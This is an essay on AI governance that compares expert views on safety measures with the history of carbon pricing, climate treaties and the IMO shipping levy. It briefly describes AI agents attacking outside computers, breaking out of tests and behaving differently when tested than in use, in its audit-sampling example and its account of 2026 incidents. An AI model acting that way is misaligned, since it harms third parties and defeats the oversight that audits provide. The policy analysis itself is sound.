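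Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five stayed above 10%. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Treating these as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

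The experts compared a world with mitigations to one without them, so a government can't tell from their answers which mitigation to choose. Christoph and Trout are both among the study's many co-authors, but Christoph proposes tradable permits and Trout proposes compulsory insurance.

Political support for a bill is also different from agreement that it would work. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, but the subjects ranged from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which 72% of officials supported regulation that ensures AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". That is a goal few people would oppose, and it doesn't specify an instrument. Only 52% supported bias audits for AI used in hiring, which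 are a specific instrument but have a narrower purpose.

Governments also adopt measures for reasons unrelated to how well they work. *GPS-Bench* (2026) compares measures by how much the public worries about the problem and how much the measure would cost industry. Governments adopted all three measures with high public concern and a low or moderate cost, such as a ban on scam calls with AI-generated voices. Experts favoured five measures that were expensive and of little public concern, and four of them failed to pass, including a licence for frontier models combined with liability. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule. *GPS-Bench* also assumes that a frontier licence would work if it passed, which critics of licensing deny.

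### Facts, values and interests

Some disagreements about instruments are factual, such as whether an audit would find dangerous behaviour. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that it is hard to design effective evaluations for generative AI, and that many regulatory tools date from when officials were worried about predictive systems. An auditor can use past loans to check a system that scores loan applications, but a general-purpose agent can do far more things than anyone has time to test.

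Suppose an agent attacks an outside computer in one of every 1,000 tasks. An auditor who watches 100 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no attack, and would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, it will carry out about 1,000 attacks. Even these estimates assume that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does when customers use it.

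The incidents of 2026 led to a similar dispute. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes them largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known security practices, such as isolating tests properly and monitoring agents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also predicts that the necessary measures will be less sweeping than the alarm suggests. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, wants much stronger measures. He says in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* that before building a system, developers should have to prove to someone with the power to refuse permission that they can control it.

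This dispute should become easier to settle with time. If companies adopt the known practices and their agents still break out, Aguirre's position will look much stronger.

Better forecasts of AI progress may resolve less disagreement than people expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of safety, two people could agree on when a very capable system will exist and still disagree about whether inspectors could keep it under control.

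Other disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. In the earlier example, an illness kills 100,000 people a year. Suppose that delaying new models by two months would postpone the cure by two months but also reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 17,000 more people would die of the illness, while the lower risk of extinction would, in expectation, save about 8,000 of the people now alive. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore oppose the delay, but someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent should support it.

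The dispute between Amodei and President Trump is partly about which risk is worse. According to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal to pace development because the United States might lose its lead over China. They may also disagree about how fast China would catch up, which is a factual question. But someone who fears Chinese dominance more than a loss of control over AI could accept all of Amodei's evidence and still reject the proposal.

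Disagreements over interests are about who pays for safeguards. Saeri and colleagues' experts thought that AI users and the general public were most exposed to the risks, while developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for reducing them. A developer that pays for a safeguard may therefore be protecting mostly other people.

The instruments differ in who pays for them. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted in The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that calling AI a threat to all humanity implies that everyone shares responsibility for what companies do. It prefers lawsuits and "ruinous damages", which the companies would pay. Taxpayers would pay much of the cost of an expanded government testing body.

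The companies can also spend money to influence the outcome. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* puts the industry's political spending at tens of millions of dollars. But companies don't always benefit from weak rules. GZERO Media suggests that developers struggling to finance and build data centres might welcome a slower pace. This is a reason to suspect their motives if they propose a slowdown, though the proposal could still be good.

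### What experts say when asked

The best-known survey of experts on AI safety measures, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), is now more than three years old. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, about half of them from leading AI laboratories. They rated their agreement with up to 50 statements about what those laboratories should do. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment and have third parties audit their models.

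This is strong evidence, but only of the weak kind of agreement, because respondents didn't have to choose between measures or say what they would give up for them. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised the level of agreement. For example, a statement that a third party should audit a model leaves open who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens if the model fails.

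The survey also asked about laboratory practices rather than laws, so a respondent could think that a responsible company would commission an audit without wanting the government to require one. Support was weaker for some practices that would involve the government. On a scale from −2 to 2, third-party model audits scored 1.8, registering large training runs with a state body 1.1, and notifying a state body before deployment 0.9.

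Laboratory staff rated that last idea 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics. They were also less keen than academics on pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Neither gap was statistically significant, and laboratory staff rated the list as a whole more favourably than academics did, so the gaps are weak evidence of self-interest.

A later study by RAND, an American research organisation, comes closer to the question of which laws would work. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures in January and February 2025. RAND used the Delphi method, so the experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. They had limited optimism that most options were feasible and desirable, and became more sceptical over the three rounds.

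Discussion therefore moved these experts more towards doubt than towards agreement on a favourite instrument. A summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) reports that incentives to find and disclose risks came out best, along with voluntary safety standards. But the summary is a poor guide to the details, since it gives the number of experts as 16 and describes them as rating nearly all the categories desirable.

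These two studies don't show that experts lost faith in regulation between 2023 and 2025, because the respondents and questions were different. RAND's experts were also judging feasibility in the first weeks of a new American administration, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. Even a survey from this year can be out of date, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges. The institute stopped collecting answers on 15 July, just before the breach became public.

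### Why the evidence is thin

Experts might agree more if they had results to look at. Urs Gasser wrote in *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) that there was a lack of empirical evidence about which interventions produce which outcomes. There is not much more evidence now, because the Californian and European rules for frontier developers are still new.

There are also very few firms to study. If a government required audits at three of six frontier AI companies, chosen at random, and the audits had no effect, each audited company would still have fewer incidents than any of the others one time in 20. In practice, legislators try to cover all the leading developers, which leaves no similar group without the rule for comparison. Comparing the same companies before and after a law is no better, because their models will have changed too.

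Comparisons between countries might eventually help show which instruments work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sets out a way of recording who bears each legal duty and what testing the rules require. But most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so researchers will learn little about what makes those developers more careful by comparing other countries' laws.

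The worst harms are rare, which makes it even harder to tell whether an instrument works. Suppose a licence is meant to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% if the licence worked and 82% if it did nothing. Someone who was initially 50% confident that it worked should be only about 53% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

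Researchers can instead count smaller incidents, which are more common. But a good reporting law will probably increase the number of reported incidents, at least at first, so a rising count could mean either that the law is working or that the models are getting worse.

Gasser proposes making rules easy to revise and running controlled experiments that lift some guardrails. The experiments would provide the missing comparison group. They are a sensible way to learn about a hiring tool, but much less suitable for an agent that might break into other people's computers.

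### Acting early or waiting

Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that this creates a dilemma for governments. Acting too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but by waiting too long they may lose the chance to govern the technology. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma.

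The right choice depends on how likely a government is to be late. Suppose a rule would cost £10 billion and prevent a disaster costing £300 billion, but there is only a 10% chance that the danger is real. The government could wait for proof. If the danger is real, there is a 50% chance that the disaster comes first, and otherwise the government adopts the rule in time. The expected cost of waiting is

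0.1 × (0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 10) = £15.5 billion,

so it is better to act now for £10 billion. If the chance of being late were only 20%, waiting would cost £6.8 billion and would be the better choice. Two people could therefore agree about the danger and the rule, and disagree about when to act because one of them has more faith in the speed of government.

Winter and Bullock want governments to improve that speed before choosing any strict rules. Their proposal rests on five assumptions:

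1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI, which could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance, because it matters for national security.
5. Building the capacity to govern takes so long that governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear.

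Governments would start by requiring developers to report information, protecting whistleblowers and sharing what they learn with allies. They would also build the capacity to test models before release, publish voluntary security standards, and write legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers.

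In the example above, suppose preparation costs £1 billion and reduces the chance of being late from 50% to 20%. Preparing and then waiting would cost £7.8 billion, less than either acting now or waiting unprepared. This is a good argument for people who share the assumptions, but it has less appeal for someone who rejects the second assumption and thinks the next few models could be catastrophic.

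The main objection is that capacity does not restrain anyone. An official who reads every incident report still can't stop a dangerous test without legal authority. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) makes this complaint about California's reporting rules and calls for a law letting the government shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

Winter and Bullock can reply that they do want regulators to have flexible powers, but the more those powers allow, the harder it is to claim that the burden is negligible. Their list includes mandatory testing before release, which could delay a model by weeks. Officials also have to be willing to use their powers when needed. If preparation reduced the chance of being late only to 40%, preparing and waiting would cost £13.6 billion, and the government should have acted at the start.

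Political interest in AI safety is unreliable, too. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, notes that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit by the time of the 2025 meeting in Paris. She recommends preparing proposals for when an incident revives concern. Events in 2026 suggest that this helps but may not be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Congress has not passed it.

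### Where views converge

Views are closest on disclosure, incident reporting and outside testing, all of which produce information. The Korea Times editorial dismisses fears of extinction but asks Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, and supports outside audits. Schuett and colleagues' respondents supported audits and incident reports, and the White House accord commits its signatories to outside auditors or evaluators. Arnold and Toner (2024) had already argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that people who fear catastrophe and people more concerned with the ethics of present-day AI shared policy interests, despite their feud.

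The two sides may agree on these instruments partly because each expects the information to prove it right. Sceptics expect incident reports to describe ordinary security lapses, while people who fear a loss of control expect them to contain warnings. The instruments are also relatively cheap. Neither reason is evidence that the instruments reduce risk by much, though they would help with the shortage of evidence.

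There is less agreement on the details. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An outside tester could be a firm that the developer hires or an official with the power to block a release. Aguirre wants testers to have that power, but many other supporters of outside testing don't.

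There is much less agreement on licences. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter to members of Congress from the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice, supports them. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but recommends binding standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a developer should need permission in advance.

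Other writers for Brookings, a Washington think tank, have taken different positions. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for legislation that avoids both self-regulation and strict approval before release. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks for now, and predicts that measures against existential risk will become necessary later.

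Caps and halts divide people most. In The Week's collection of views from September 2026, Bernie Sanders demands a ban on superintelligence, the columnist Ezra Klein proposes barring AI models from writing their own code, the *Washington Post* prefers liability, and Trump dismisses the warnings as a "HOAX". Party membership predicts these views poorly. The Republican governors of Florida and Utah are pursuing state rules despite Trump, and some progressives think that talk of all-powerful machines distracts from pollution and job losses.

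People also disagree about a halt because its value depends on who else joins. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, considers proposals for pauses and bans sensible but warns that they may fail if each company or country acts alone. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, and thinks it should avoid developing AI at full speed even if China refuses. Someone could accept the rest of his argument but reject that last step, and support a halt only as part of a treaty.

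## Climate policy: agreement on a carbon price, and treaties without one

Climate policy gives some idea of how much expert agreement on an instrument helps negotiators. Economists largely agree that governments should use a tax or a market in permits to put a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide that people and firms emit. The evidence for carbon pricing is far better than the evidence for any AI licence or audit. Yet no global treaty requires its members to charge their own emitters.

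### Why economists favour a price

Carbon dioxide is unusually well suited to a price. Every tonne does the same damage because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so the same charge is right for a Polish power station and a Brazilian lorry. Officials can also calculate emissions from the amount of fuel burned. A litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, as Ritchie and Rosado (2026) note in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* A government can therefore collect the charge from refineries without inspecting anyone's car.

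A price also leads firms to make the cheapest cuts first. Suppose a government wants two factories to cut their combined emissions by 200 tonnes. The first can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne and the second for $80. If each has to cut 100 tonnes, the total cost is $10,000. If the government charges $50 a tonne instead, the first factory makes all 200 tonnes of cuts for $4,000, provided it has that much to cut, and the second keeps emitting and pays the charge. The climate benefits just as much, and the government doesn't need to know which factory has the lower costs.

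The saving depends on the tonnes being interchangeable. If the pollutant were soot and the second factory stood next to a school, the harm from letting it keep polluting could outweigh the saving. Permits for AI training have the same problem.

### The economists' statement and its critics

In January 2019 a group of American economists called for a carbon tax in the Wall Street Journal's *Economists’ Statement on Carbon Dividends* (2019). The first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates and four former heads of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed, and the Climate Leadership Council, which organised the statement, calls it the largest by economists in history. It makes five recommendations:

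1. A carbon tax is the most cost-effective way to cut emissions at the necessary scale and speed.
2. The tax should rise every year until the country meets its emissions goals, and the government should not keep the revenue.
3. A high enough tax should replace regulations that cut emissions less efficiently.
4. Importers should pay a matching charge at the border, so that firms don't simply move abroad.
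5. The government should return the money to citizens in equal payments.

In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Leading economists offer 5 carbon tax recommendations*, Columbia University economist Noah Kaufman classed the first recommendation as an economic principle but noted that experts disagree on parts of the list. Yoram Bauman, who had led a campaign for a carbon tax in Washington State, wrote in *Why I'm not signing the Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* (Stand-Up Economist) that he agreed with the vast majority of the statement but would not sign it.

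Economists agree more firmly on having a carbon price than on how to set it. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, 2,500 economists signed a similar statement in 1997 that proposed auctioned permits as well as taxes. The 2019 statement leaves out permits. Kaufman also pointed out that a tax that rises until the country meets its goals is set to reach a quantity of emissions, and may be higher or lower than the damage a tonne of emissions does.

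Economists also don't agree on how much damage that is. Ritchie and Rosado cite a database of about 11,500 estimates from 147 studies, in which the median is $103 a tonne and the mean is $165. A second analysis gives $132. So economists agree on the instrument but not on how high the price should be. Their agreement is still much stronger than any in AI policy, because they have compared a carbon price with the alternatives. In a University of Chicago survey of about 40 prominent economists from across the political spectrum, nearly all agree that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than other policies.

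The critics mostly accept that a carbon price would be efficient if governments set it high enough, but doubt that they will. Cullenward and Victor (2020) argue in *Making Climate Policy Work* that voters and industries notice a carbon price and resist it, so politicians keep it low and rely on regulation and industrial policy for most of the actual emissions cuts. Canada's experience supports their argument. It returned most of the money from its federal fuel charge to households, much as the economists recommend, but still dropped the charge in April 2025. Worldwide carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year, largely because of Canada, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

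Even a high carbon price leaves some problems unsolved. Firms do too little work on improving solar panels unless somebody subsidises it, because competitors copy the improvements and take some of the benefit. Software entrepreneur Steve Newman gives another example in his 2023 essay for Second Thoughts, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Polluters often ignore insulation that would save them money, through ignorance or fear of risk. A carbon price that slightly increases the saving may not change their minds, but a building standard would require them to insulate.

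Many economists accept subsidies for research alongside a carbon price. The main dispute is over the statement's third recommendation, that the price should replace regulations. If a government gives up a working efficiency standard in exchange for a carbon tax, and the next government abolishes the tax, the country is left with neither.

### What carbon prices have achieved

Carbon prices have been in use for more than 30 years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 studies of 21 pricing schemes. Each study compared emissions under a price with an estimate of what they would have been without one. Emissions fell in at least 17 of the schemes, even though most prices were low. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published,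 and correcting for this lowered the range to 4% to 15%.

Those figures seem to conflict with an earlier review, *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green, 2021), which concluded that most carbon prices cut emissions by no more than 2% a year and took this as a reason for scepticism. But a cut of 1% a year for ten years adds up to nearly 10%, so the two reviews may differ less in their findings than in how they describe them. Both results are far short of net zero, and neither shows what a price of $100 a tonne would do, because very few governments have charged that much.

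In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) compared prices with other instruments, using about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022. They searched statistically for sudden large falls in emissions, found only 63, and checked which policies had come into force around the same time. Subsidies, bans and building codes seldom produced a large fall on their own and did better in combination, often with a price or tax. Taxes were the main exception and sometimes produced a large fall alone.

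This is good evidence against relying on subsidies and standards alone, and some evidence against the idea that a carbon price makes other policies unnecessary. However, the method can't detect a policy that works slowly. If a research subsidy made solar power cheap in every country 20 years later, it would not show up as a sudden fall in emissions in the country that paid for it.

The European Union's permit market, which opened in 2005, is the most thoroughly studied scheme. Governments issued too many permits at first, and by the end of 2007 the price was close to zero. It was below €10 for much of the following decade. The EU later began withdrawing surplus permits, and the price reached €100 in early 2023. By 2024 the power stations and factories in the market were emitting about half as much as in 2005, although recession and subsidies for wind and solar power account for part of the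 fall.

Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) isolated the carbon market's effect by comparing regulated sites with similar ones that were too small for the rules to cover. They found that the market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without hurting profits or employment.

National governments have kept adopting carbon prices although no treaty requires them to. There are now 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, seven more than a year earlier, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). They cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* reports that India, Japan and Vietnam are among the latest countries to introduce a carbon price. In 2010 carbon prices covered 7% of carbon dioxide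 emissions.

Most of these prices are much too low to match the damage emissions cause. The average is nearly $21 a tonne, twice what it was ten years ago. If that is the average for emissions that have a price, the average for all emissions is about $6. Ritchie and Rosado find that less than 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions face a price above $100, while most schemes charge less than $10. A price of $10 a tonne adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, which a driver would hardly notice among the usual monthly changes. At $100 the increase is about 15%.

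### How AI differs from carbon

Climate policy has many advantages that AI regulation lacks. The table compares the two problems and shows how each difference is likely to affect efforts to reach an AI treaty.

| Feature | Carbon dioxide | Advanced AI | Effect on an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | A tonne, which officials can calculate from fuel | FLOP of training compute, but no unit of danger | Harder |
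| Link from unit to harm | Every tonne does the same damage | Equal amounts of compute can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one | Harder |
| Number of actors | Billions of people and firms, in every country | A handful of frontier developers, mostly in two countries | Easier |
| Time lag | Damage builds up over decades | Harm can occur during testing or soon after release | Mixed |
| Substitutes | Solar, wind and batteries, often cheaper than fossil fuels | No separate, safe technology that does the same work | Harder |
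| Military value | Armies need fuel, but most emissions are civilian | High, for example in hacking and intelligence | Harder |
| Evidence from past policy | Dozens of evaluations of 21 pricing schemes | Rules for frontier developers are new and cover few firms | Harder |

Most of the rows count against an agreement on AI, but some matter more than others. The small number of developers is a very large advantage. Ending carbon emissions means replacing boilers, cars, steelworks and power stations all over the world. A government that wants to slow frontier AI has to deal with only a few companies, which depend on chips from a few factories. The White House accord in September needed only six company heads.

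The advantage could disappear if algorithms improve so much that many more firms can train dangerous models. It also has a drawback, because a government may regard its one leading AI company as a national asset and refuse to let foreigners restrain it, whereas no single coal plant matters much to a country's international standing.

The shorter time lag makes AI safeguards easier to justify to voters than emissions cuts. A politician who cuts emissions today imposes costs on present voters for the benefit of people in 2080. If a dangerous AI model might cause a disaster next year, the voters who pay for safeguards also benefit from them. But the shorter lag also leaves negotiators much less time. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979, agreed the Kyoto Protocol 18 years later and the Paris Agreement 18 years after that. If the British summit of 2023 was the AI equivalent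 of the first conference, the equivalent of Kyoto would, at the same pace, be due in 2041.

Newman sees further reasons for optimism about AI. Many people in the industry admit that their product is dangerous, which few oil executives did for decades. Delay also usually makes AI safer, whereas in climate policy red tape now mostly holds up wind farms and power lines. He expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That is plausible for tests and audits but wrong for a long halt, because the main loss would be the medicines and other benefits that people had to do without.

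Newman's main advice is to copy how climate policy advanced. In his view, elegant policies such as carbon pricing proved hard to enact, and progress came from an "ugly mishmash" of standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. AI policy may need a similar patchwork. Newman is right that reformers shouldn't wait for an ideal instrument, but he underrates carbon markets. He describes them as often too full of loopholes to do much good, but evaluations published since he wrote show that even weak ones usually cut emissions.

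Newman's advice to be patient has held up less well. He expected the most serious risks to come in the middle and long run, so he wanted people to build organisations and relationships first. Those are worth having anyway, but the patchwork of climate measures took decades to assemble, and it worked partly because each subsidy helped make a clean substitute cheaper. A patchwork of AI rules would have no such effect unless it funded research that made safe systems as useful as unsafe ones, and Newman doubts that safe AI will ever have the economic advantage.

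### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators had an easier problem in most of these respects, and they had the economists' first statement in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty used part of what economists recommended. It gave industrialised countries national limits for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5% below their 1990 emissions. It also created a permit market among governments, in which a country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to another. But no government had to charge its own factories or drivers for their emissions, and developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

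The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that strict, collectively negotiated targets probably discouraged some countries from joining, but that is only part of the explanation. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators objected to who would pay. American negotiators had pressed for emissions trading, so the choice of instrument was hardly the reason the country stayed out.

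Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. It must submit this target and strengthen it over time, but has no legal duty to achieve it. More than 190 parties joined. The agreement doesn't mention carbon pricing, and the decision that accompanied it only recognises that pricing can play a role. Countries may trade emission reductions.

It isn't obvious whether a strict treaty with narrow coverage is better than a looser one with broad coverage. If countries that produce a quarter of the world's emissions cut theirs by 20%, the total falls by 5%. If countries that produce 95% of emissions cut theirs by 5%, the total falls by almost as much. The looser treaty has more potential for deeper cuts later, but only if its members keep their promises. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, judges that most countries have missed their climate targets because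 nobody enforces them and a country can always withdraw. The United States has twice begun to withdraw from the Paris Agreement.

Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, compares AI governance with the regimes for aviation, climate, organic food and open-source software. He finds that AI governance is closest to climate in its balance between international and national control, since governments agree on broad goals and principles together and settle the details at home. He finds that its monitoring is a mixture and partly resembles that of organic food, where producers can choose a favourable auditor.

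His comparison is useful as a forecast. If governments carry on as they have, an AI treaty will probably resemble the Paris Agreement, with many members and little enforcement. Such a treaty might not work for AI, because a single country that ignored a ban on dangerous training could defeat the purpose of the ban, while a country that misses its climate target makes warming slightly worse for everybody.

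The *Harvard International Review* article is more hopeful. It takes the climate treaties as evidence that rival states can cooperate on what matters most to them, and suggests that a broad AI agreement could at least symbolise the possibility of diplomacy. But it concedes that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves in AI than in climate policy. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so a symbolic agreement that left them out would restrain hardly anyone.

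Even the climate talks look less encouraging now than when the article appeared in early 2025. The COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without an overall agreement, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009 (Vasilopoulos, 2026, *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*). The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of Arab states opposed any explicit mention of a phase-out. The United States did not attend. Delegates did adopt many smaller decisions (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*). Countries disagreed over whether to name fossil fuels as the cause of climate change and who would pay for adapting to it, and a better economic instrument would not have settled either question.

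### The shipping levy

The Kyoto and Paris negotiators never came close to a common carbon price, so neither treaty is a perfect test. Governments did come close at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, mostly outside any country's territory, so a global rule makes more sense for them than for most industries. In 2023 the IMO set a target of net-zero emissions by about 2050, and in April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, with 63 states in favour (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025).

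The framework combined a fuel standard with a price. Each ship would have to meet two limits on emissions per unit of energy, one stricter than the other, and both would tighten over time. Its owner would initially pay $100 for each tonne above the stricter limit and $380 for each tonne that was above the looser one too. If a ship emitted 3,000 tonnes over the stricter limit, and 1,000 of those were also over the looser one, the bill would be

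2,000 × $100 + 1,000 × $380 = $580,000.

The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The framework was already a compromise, because shipowners would pay nothing for emissions within the limits. Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, which is closer to the economists' ideal.

Formal adoption was due in October 2025. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The trade newspaper Lloyd's List reported that Russia, China and large oil exporters voted for the delay and EU countries voted against it, except Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets and abstained.

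The year's delay did not produce a consensus. Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* reports that 55 countries spoke in favor of the framework and its carbon price at a meeting that ended in May 2026, while 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it. Some of the 51 wanted to remove the price entirely. Amendments to the shipping treaty need two-thirds of the votes, and the 55 supporters made up 52% of the 106 countries on the two sides.

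In the week to 4 December 2026 the members met again in London and, without holding a vote, agreed on the outline of a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text replaces the two limits with one, which will split in two at a later date, and leaves the targets open. Shipowners who miss their target could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Since they might earn a return on those investments, some could profit from missing the target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how the option was supposed to work.

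Talks resume in April 2027. The rules could not take effect before 2029, and ships would not have to comply until 2030. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision would have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks that the rules need. This is reasonable, since a shipping rule works badly if major ports and flag states ignore it. But avoiding a vote also gives determined opponents a reason to hold out. The minister who spoke for Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, said it might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

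Governments in the shipping talks disagreed over instruments. The United States proposed a voluntary scheme that would reward cleaner fuels, including liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. Several delegations also argued that the part of the shipping treaty they were amending doesn't allow mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Someone could conclude that the talks failed because governments never shared the economists' view.

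Economists can agree on a carbon price without governments agreeing to one, and only governments sign treaties. Governments divided largely according to what they stood to gain or lose. Large oil producers led the opposition to the price, and the countries most exposed to rising seas were among its strongest supporters. Another evaluation showing that carbon prices work would have given the Saudi delegation no reason to change its vote, because a price that works reduces demand for oil.

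A carbon price keeps the total cost of cutting emissions low, but it doesn't determine who bears that cost. If a levy would make the world $100 billion better off and one group of countries $20 billion worse off, those countries will resist it unless the others compensate them. The fund in the shipping framework was meant for poorer countries, and oil exporters could expect little from it.

Expert agreement on a carbon price has therefore not been enough to produce a global treaty that uses one, even though officials can measure emissions and have decades of evidence. If AI researchers agreed on licences or a cap on training, they would still have to persuade the governments that expected to lose from them. The history of carbon pricing can't show whether a treaty is possible without expert agreement, because economists had largely agreed on a carbon price before Kyoto.

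## How disagreement over measures can obstruct a treaty

The claim that governments must agree on measures before they can sign a treaty therefore has to stand on its own reasoning. Applied to AI, it runs like this:

1. A binding treaty has to specify what each party will do.
2. A government accepts a costly duty only if it expects the measure to work and the other parties to comply.
3. Governments disagree about which measures would make advanced AI safer.
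4. So they will not bind themselves to any.

### Two states and two measures

An invented example helps show how much disagreement it takes to block a treaty. States A and B can each adopt measure X, such as a licence for training, or measure Y, such as compulsory insurance. Adopting either measure costs a state 4 units. If the measure works, each state gains 3 units for every state that adopts it, because safer developers in one country also protect people in the other. A thinks X has a 0.9 chance of working and Y a 0.4 chance. B thinks the reverse.

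If both adopt X, A expects 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, while B expects 0.4 × 6 − 4 = −1.6. The table compares each possibility with doing nothing.

| Arrangement | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt X | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Both adopt Y | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Each adopts its own favourite | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both adopt X and Y | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Only A adopts X | −1.3 | 1.2 |

Neither state will sign the other's treaty, and no compromise in the table is better for both than doing nothing. A can't pay B to accept X either, because A would offer at most 1.4 and B would want at least 1.6.

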